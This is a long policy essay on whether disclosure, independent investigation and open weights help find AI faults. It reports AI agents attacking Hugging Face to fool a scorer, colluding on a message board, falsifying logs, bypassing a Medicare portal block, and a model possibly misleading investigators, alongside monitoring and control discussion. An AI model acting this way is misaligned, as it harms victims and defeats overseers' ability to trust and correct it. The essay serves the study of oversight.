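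Hugging Face's records also supported part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said that its models were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to excuse its attacker, so this is better evidence than OpenAI's assurance.

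### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders look at its records. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI could escape human control, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited them back to study more data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the main message board, interviews with nine researchers and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

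The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so an agent that keeps working on one of those programs has few options except cheating. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignments, but they took part anyway.

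Some agents also researched how to falsify or delete records of their actions. They managed to falsify something in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the examples investigators found were small trials that were easy to spot, but a good forgery would be hard to find, and METR can't rule out having missed some.

The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive for the break-in. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, and it still described the attack that way in its technical report. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they were looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI had never set up such a check. A developer who accepted OpenAI's account would lock up the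 answers more securely, which would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are attacking the scoring.

The investigators could answer only the questions in an agreed scope, for a period that OpenAI chose. It ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine:

- the message boards that agents had used since May;
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure;
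- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs worked;
- how the behavior arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

The list of warning signs from May to early July comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked whether it is complete, so it is not fully known who noticed problems during that period.

The investigators' access was limited too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the main model or directly reach the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for datasets. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the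 point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators on purpose.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It limited the verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning to thirty, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a footnote, METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator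 with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Even so, the investigation gave the public an account that neither the victim nor the press could have provided. Fortune (2026) reports that METR's report ran to 91 pages, while OpenAI's own report, released the same day, ran to 37. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so the two disagree in places where a jointly edited document might have hidden the difference.

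### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

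The public heard about the breach 98 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed it. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told no one in Australia until 30 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address that researchers normally use to report security weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 14 days after OpenAI told the government.

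In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI told the victim on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. The Medicare breach was much less severe, which may explain some of the difference. But Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, whereas only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. When it published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days and still had not told the Australian government.

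The government's own systems also failed to detect the breach. Albanese said part of the official investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon began with an apology and said the company's response "was not good enough". He told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also said the delay arose because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, so nobody called a minister.

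Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach, and no law required the company to look for it.

The known extent of the incident also grew. When Albanese announced the breach, Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites.

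KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case, and the company reported it in a week when Australian politicians were about to question it. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

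### Who found what

The developers found a good share of these failures themselves, partly because they hold the records. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. No newspaper or university could do that, even with access to the data. Searching past activity for unforeseen faults will probably remain the developer's job, and outsiders can at best check how well it was done.

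OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face attack. It might have done so without any publicity, since its own alarm had gone off on 19 July, but the earlier alarms of 27 June and 5 July had led at most to repairs. Hugging Face's decision to publish before it knew who had attacked it therefore probably helped to expose breaches unrelated to Hugging Face.

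A policy that relies on victims to notice attacks would work best for the organisations that need the least help. Few victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face, a technology company with its own specialists and AI tools. The Medicare portal, by contrast, was a dated system that the government now plans to move to a better-protected platform.

In the two OpenAI cases, reporters mostly spread and compared accounts that others had published. They contributed more in the Google case, which the company confirmed only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and apparently in the German one. METR and Redwood Research provided a better explanation of the attack after it was already widely known.

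This account covers only disclosed cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, many times the number in the table. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

The missing cases also distort the average delay, because the slowest disclosures have not happened yet. If an agent breached another portal on 18 June and the news takes 150 days to come out, the public will not learn of it until 15 November 2026. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the average for the cases in the table.

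Readers also can't use the table to rank the developers. OpenAI has the most entries, but it has also searched its records at great expense and faced a parliamentary inquiry. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The committee could not check this claim, though it may well be true. A company that had never searched could also have said that it knew of no breaches.

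## Does publishing findings and test results catch faults sooner?

Someone who hears only that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach can't tell how good the search was. If Anthropic also published its search method, which records it covered, and the share of deliberately planted breaches the search missed, outsiders could judge how reliable the claim is, although they still couldn't search the transcripts themselves. Publication is therefore better at exposing mistakes in a developer's tests and reasoning than at exposing events that only the developer can see.

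### How outsiders use a published result

The most familiar use of published results is replication, in which another team repeats a test to see whether it gets the same result. This can reveal a software bug, a lucky run or a step the developer forgot to mention. Replication is harder in AI than in many sciences because the team needs the same model, questions and instructions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate every result, since some tests use private versions of a model or private questions.

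Critics can also question whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a good description of the test may be all they need. For example, a developer may report that its model did badly on questions about dangerous biology. If the testers left the safeguards on, the model may have refused to answer, so the low score is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

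When several companies publish test results in a similar format, readers can compare them. They may notice that one company skips a test all the others run, or that its threshold for concern is much higher than anyone else's.

Publication can also give defenders early warning. If a model is close to being able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly before the model goes on sale. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose such abilities soon after they notice them. A system card published on the day of release gives defenders no time to prepare, and some appear later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card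 for GPT-4.1.

### Two claims that outsiders took further

In 2024, OpenAI published a system card for its model o1-preview that included tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Luca Righetti, a researcher who later helped write STREAM, praised OpenAI for sharing the tests but argued that they could not settle the question. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the much harder task of helping someone in a laboratory. A model that fails such questions probably can't help much, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Righetti wrote, in an analysis quoted by Transformer, that he couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk and didn't know whether OpenAI could either.

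He had shown that the published evidence didn't support OpenAI's confidence, though not that the model was dangerous. A safety claim that lacks enough evidence is faulty even if it happens to be true. But the company had already released the model, so his criticism could only improve later tests.

In November 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, extended a claim by combining numbers that Anthropic had published separately. Anthropic's monitoring software reads the records of its internal AI agents and flags suspicious ones. One Anthropic post said that the software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, and another said that it flags about 100,000 a week, of which staff read about 50. In a footnote to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues did the division:

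- 100,000 flags at one or two per thousand implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week;
- 50 human reviews therefore cover between one in a million and one in two million transcripts.

Anthropic had not published the total. The estimate covers only its most-used internal platform. A low rate of human review isn't necessarily a fault, because software checks the records first, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on what the software flags and how it summarises those flags for people. Anthropic said it had not extensively tested the summaries or the human review.

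Neither critic needed the company's permission or much money, but both found weaknesses in the evidence for safety rather than a new fault in a model. Betley's team found such a fault by training GPT-4o themselves, and METR corrected OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack by reading transcripts that OpenAI had not made public. There is little direct evidence that system cards alone have helped outsiders find dangerous faults in models.

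### What developers disclose

One reason may be that the companies publish too little for critics to work with. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers one thing a company could disclose about its data, its model or the model's use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
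|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 looks worse than it was. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several stricter. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that all scored 32 or less. Without these four, the average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change in method, because the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports and credited them for new disclosures in those reports.

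Even so, some companies became more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Meta, which published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, lost 29 points on the index, and OpenAI lost 14.

IBM scored highest at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest at 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain nothing from an excellent one. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and their scores average 30.

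Many of the index's indicators, such as water use and the pay of data workers, have little to do with finding dangerous faults, so we shouldn't read it as a ranking of safety. Its results on testing are more relevant. Most companies report a wide range of tests but often leave out details others would need to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

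The STREAM standard is an attempt to fix this for one kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It asks a developer to report:

- the danger that the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with the model's answer;
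- the number of questions and how people or software graded the answers;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and what the testers did to get its best performance;
- average and best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs;
- how well people did on the same test, or why that comparison would make no sense;
- the overall conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

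Small omissions can make a result hard to use. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used an outside benchmark on laboratory protocols but made the multiple-choice questions open-ended. This sensible change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who don't know exactly what changed can't compare the score with anyone else's.

STREAM sets a standard only for reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test, though critics could much more easily explain why the test was poor. The questions about time and disagreement may be the most valuable, because the answers would show whether a company rushed its decision or overruled its own experts.

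Developers also publish safety frameworks, their policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

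Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They plan for familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but say little about how they would notice anything else. These low scores lend some support to an argument that advocates of scrutiny often make, that outsiders are needed because insiders will not foresee everything.

The wording of the frameworks also makes broken promises hard to prove. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, critics cannot later show that it broke a commitment by not pausing. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not conduct, so a company may be more or less careful than its score suggests. Companies can also revise the graded documents, and some had already weakened their commitments without giving a clear justification.

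### AI that does the companies' own research

A system card describes one model at its public release. Readers can't learn from it how much of the developer's research and safety testing is now done by AI agents, or who checks the agents' work. This matters because a faulty agent could spoil the tests of its successor.

The available figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measures and when to publish them. In the disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic said that its model Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent six months earlier. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result. OpenAI instead reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in its research organisation. Readers can't tell from these two figures which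 company relies more on AI.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how well the checks work. A company could plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a backdoor in a computer program, and publish the share that got past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Companies have begun to test their monitoring software this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

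They would also have companies report how long it takes to notice a problem, begin reviewing it and stop it. OpenAI has released such figures for one incident. Its software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A general promise of "real-time monitoring" would not have shown that the longest delay came after the review began.

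Apollo Research has tested monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI, and demand for its services would probably grow if its proposals became standard. This warrants some caution about the recommendations, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

### What happened when software flaws became public

The best measurements of publication's effect come from ordinary software. Security researchers have long argued over whether to announce a flaw publicly or tell only the vendor, the company responsible for the program. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from SecurityFocus, a website about security flaws, and CERT, a centre that receives reports of flaws and coordinates repairs.

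They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a repair, or patch, at a given moment if it hasn't done so already. Writing h for that chance, they found roughly:

h(public flaw) ≈ 2.5 × h(secret flaw)

If a vendor had a 1 percent chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, half of such flaws would remain after 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5 percent, half would be fixed in about 27 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so who publishes a flaw may matter as well as whether it is published.

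Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) concludes that private disclosure made patches take 35 percent longer, after adjusting for severity and other differences. The blog post uses the same researchers' data from 2001 to 2003. The raw figures can mislead because they show that vendors fixed publicly disclosed flaws more slowly. According to the post, this is because people tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors hurry to fix those.

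However, the printed results seem to show the opposite. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means an earlier patch, and the post's average coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The blogger either mislabeled the variable or misread the output, so the post shouldn't count as confirmation of Arora and colleagues. Readers can spot the problem only because the blogger published the output along with the conclusion.

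The 2010 finding is good evidence that publicity makes vendors act, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Arora and colleagues measured how fast vendors repaired known flaws, not how fast anyone found them. Many of the announcements came from outsiders whom the vendor could not overrule, whereas an AI developer writes its own system card. Programmers can often correct a faulty line of code, but a model's bad behavior may survive further training or become harder to detect, as happened when one developer tried to train away cheating. Publishing a flaw also puts people who have not installed the patch at risk, because any attacker can read about it.

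### When the finding itself is dangerous

Bostrom analysed this last problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). Some true information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, is dangerous because of its detail. Sometimes the general idea is enough, because knowing what is possible saves an attacker from futile attempts. Even public information can become more dangerous if experts draw attention to it, because a prominent warning may show an attacker which of many possible methods is best.

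Publishing tests of dangerous abilities is risky because the most convincing evidence may also be the most useful to an attacker. Published safety methods can also enter the training data of later models.

In 2011 and 2012, virologists and governments fought over whether to publish the full details of research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered viruses based on H5N1 so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

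Supporters of full publication replied that health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild and farmed birds. They also doubted that anyone could keep the details secret while sharing them with everyone who had a legitimate use for them. The American government planned to set up a system for this but had none ready. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board looked at revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously in Kawaoka's case and by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

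No publicly known attack has used these papers, but that doesn't prove the decision to publish them was right, since the fear was of a rare disaster. The dispute also shows that a last-minute review can do little. By the time the board gave its advice, the experiments were over, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and other people had seen the manuscripts. The obvious precaution for AI developers is to agree, before anyone runs a test, on who may receive dangerous results.

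### Who gains more from a publication?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that discussions about publishing AI research had borrowed too much from the debate over software flaws. Disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the vendor can send users a patch. But many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which take longer to fix.

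Their criteria are whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether defenders could find a good remedy and spread it. If a developer discovers that its unreleased model can help a beginner with a difficult step in making a pathogen, the answers would differ greatly depending on whether it publishes only that conclusion or the full record of the test.

| Question | Conclusion only | All questions and answers |
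|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Probably, once many people use the model | Perhaps not for years |
| Could they use it? | Only with access to the model and a way past its safeguards | A capable group might, even without the model |
| Would more people work on a defence? | Yes, including health agencies and rival developers | A few specialists, who could receive it privately |
| Is there an effective defence? | In part, through safeguards and the screening of DNA orders | Much the same, aimed more precisely |
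| Could it reach everyone in time? | Safeguards quickly, medical defences slowly | No faster |

In this example, publishing the conclusion probably helps defenders more than attackers. Adding the full record helps attackers considerably but defenders only a little. Even the conclusion alone may direct attackers to the step, so the developer might name the general danger without naming the step.

The answer would be different if the model had found a flaw in a widely used program. The vendor could repair it, and publishing the details after the patch would help other programmers avoid the same mistake. Attackers could still use those details to break into unpatched machines, so the timing would matter more than the decision to publish.

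### Graded disclosure

Information hazards are a strong objection to publishing everything, but a much weaker one to giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public would get the conclusion, the score that would have caused alarm, the number of questions, the state of the safeguards and any serious disagreement among the staff. A few qualified outsiders would get the questions and answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of this in which the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report.

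The outside body should check whether the missing passages would help an attacker, since a company could otherwise use the word "hazard" to hide an embarrassing result. It should also check whether those passages support the published conclusion, because confirming only the danger gives the public no further reason to believe the company.

The developer should also mark each redaction and give a general reason for it, so that readers know an argument has a gap. According to Pistillo and colleagues, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which they describe as the most extensive independent assessment so far. Even if the redactions are marked, readers of such a report have to rely mainly on their trust in the assessors.

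Restricting the details reduces the number of critics, which makes faults more likely to be missed even when the company is honest. Three independent critics who each have a 5 percent chance of noticing a fault will all miss it 86 percent of the time, far more often than the fifty in the earlier example. Experts with full access should each do much better than 5 percent, but even if each had a 50 percent chance, all three would miss one fault in eight. A developer should therefore restrict only the parts that would help an attacker and publish the design of the test.

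Some details need to be withheld only for a time. CERT usually gave vendors 45 days before it published a flaw, which gave them time to repair it but didn't let them choose the date. A developer could likewise tell the people at risk first and commit to a publication date. OpenAI had set no such date when it found the Medicare breach, and it took 30 days to send an email. There may never be a safe date to publish a method of making a pathogen, and those details should stay with the few people who need them.

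## Does the case for openness extend to releasing the models themselves?

A developer can remove the dangerous parts of a test report and publish the rest, but it can't do this with a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gets everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has noticed yet. Advocates of releasing weights therefore rely on other arguments, about power and ownership as well as safety.

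### Power and ownership

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made the political case in 2023, when governments were considering licences for AI developers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. He reasons from there:

- A regulator that insists on safe models must keep the public away from the weights and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window.
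- Company staff will still have the full model. So will thieves who copy it and organisations that can afford to train their own, which he thought might cost about $100 million. They can retrain it and use it to build better ones.
- If AI becomes as powerful as some of its makers expect, these groups could become more powerful than any state. Historically, such large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation.

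Howard concludes that the restrictions could bring about the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. He would rather repeat what he sees as the successful gamble of the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He thinks most people would use powerful models to create and to protect, and that experts of every kind could help find and counter threats. He would regulate risky uses of AI, require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen weak points such as machines that print DNA.

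Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on the policy but argues that only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user. Customers of a closed service use the model on the company's terms, which the company can change.

Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests and training runs, so this is no longer a good reason to leave development unregulated. But most of the agents known to be responsible belonged to companies that keep their best models closed, which somewhat supports his distrust of them.

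His worry about concentrated power is serious, but open weights only partly address it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, so it is of little use to people without expensive hardware. Access to its weights also doesn't give them the chips or data to train a successor.

### What researchers learned by opening models

People who use a model through a website see only its answers. Researchers with the weights can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can alter the model however they like. Howard quotes experts at Stanford and Princeton who argued that without this access, outsiders might not find weaknesses before they cause harm.

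Some research from 2025 supports them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to tell whether the model was reading a test question or an ordinary request. The classifier could do this, and it also classified existing safety tests as tests. Llama 3.3 therefore seems to contain the information it would need to behave differently when tested, which would be hard to establish from its answers alone.

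In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the fault that Betley's team had found in GPT-4o, this time using an open-weight Qwen model. They found a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied its hostile answers. When they removed this pattern from other versions of the model, which they had made hostile with different training examples, much of the hostility disappeared.

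Betley's team discovered the fault without open weights, but outsiders needed some model's weights to work out what was happening inside.

Both studies used models well below the current frontier, so their results may not carry over to the most capable models. They also show that much of the scientific benefit comes from weights that are fairly safe to publish. Some faults will probably appear only in very capable models, as supporters of open weights can point out, but that is a reason to give those models' weights to researchers, not to everyone.

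Outsiders also learn little about a company from its open weights. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code secret. A researcher can examine the finished model without learning what the developer's own tests found or whether its agents broke into anything during training.

Open models have also helped defenders, including Hugging Face when safeguards on commercial models hindered its investigation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it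 didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt a victim. But a closed developer could also solve that problem by giving vetted defenders a version of its model without those safeguards.

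### Nobody can recall a release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open-source software has mostly been a great success, but they expect very capable models to be different. Users can disable a released model's safeguards or train it to do new and dangerous things. Faults take a lot of time and money to find and are often difficult to repair. If the developer publishes a repaired version, it cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the fault have good reason not to.

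The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar list in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options if it releases the model openly. Even the safeguards it trains into the model are often easy to reverse, and they barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

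A partial remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of several small models. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and the models resisted this retraining much better than those with ordinary safeguards. But a model trained this way could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt. The method also requires the developer to know beforehand which knowledge is dangerous, so it offers little protection against abilities that nobody foresaw.

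Releasing a model can also make its use harder to scrutinise. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had a record to search. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach in its own logs. Open weights let outsiders study the model itself far better, but evidence of how people use it is scattered across private machines.

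Some people who value open models share this concern. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, is by an author who considers open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and doesn't currently want to regulate open models. The author argues that nearly all the defences closed developers describe assume that dangerous people won't have the weights. The only proposals that don't assume this involve something like worldwide surveillance of people who run AI. Howard feared the same surveillance, but as a result of restricting models.

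### When the developer is surprised

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with further training. The company wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Its scores on tests of exploiting security flaws had more than doubled.

Z.ai noticed this before it released the weights. On 14 August 2026 it announced a two-week delay to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners and then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

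In late September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial reason to say this. A month later, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

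Z.ai already knew that the model was good at exploiting flaws, so this was a new instance of a known danger. A closed developer could have blocked such requests or suspended accounts. Z.ai couldn't do either for the copies already on other people's machines. The result also weakens the view that defenders with good AI will repair weaknesses faster, because here the repair showed where to attack.

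Developers decide whether to release weights based on what they know at the time, and important knowledge may come later, as the example of step-by-step prompting suggests. Seger and colleagues add that once people can retrain a model and connect it to other systems, its range of behavior may change in ways no one could have tested beforehand.

To see what a late discovery costs, suppose that a fault does harm at a steady rate and the developer finds it after three months. A closed developer that repairs the model at once limits the damage to three months' worth. Now suppose the weights are public, people use the model for three years, and 90 percent of them switch to the repaired version as soon as it appears. The damage is then:

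3 + (0.1 × 33) = 6.3 months' worth

That is about twice as much, which may be tolerable if the fault causes accidents among well-meaning users. But if attackers cause the harm, they will be among the 10 percent who keep the old version, and the harm will continue for all 36 months.

### Ways to share a model without giving it away

Seger and colleagues identified three main benefits of open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They proposed other ways to pursue each. Developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get, and let the public influence important decisions through democratic oversight. Seger and colleagues thought some models would be too risky to release at first but might become safe to release later, as society's defences improved.

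These arrangements differ in how much they let outsiders check:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What remains hidden or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Smaller or hosted versions, and early signs of misuse | How people will use and alter the final weights |
| Monitored interface | Answers, and sometimes the effects of further training | Activations, and often whether the company has changed the model |
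| Research access under agreement | Activations, weights or versions without safeguards, if the agreement allows it | Whatever the agreement leaves out |
| Restricted functions | Approved testers can try the dangerous abilities | Nearly everyone else sees only refusals |
| Open weights | Almost anything about the finished model | Training data, internal tests and other people's use |

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the classic example of a staged release. According to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. But a small version may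 lack an ability that appears in the large one, so the early stages can be falsely reassuring.

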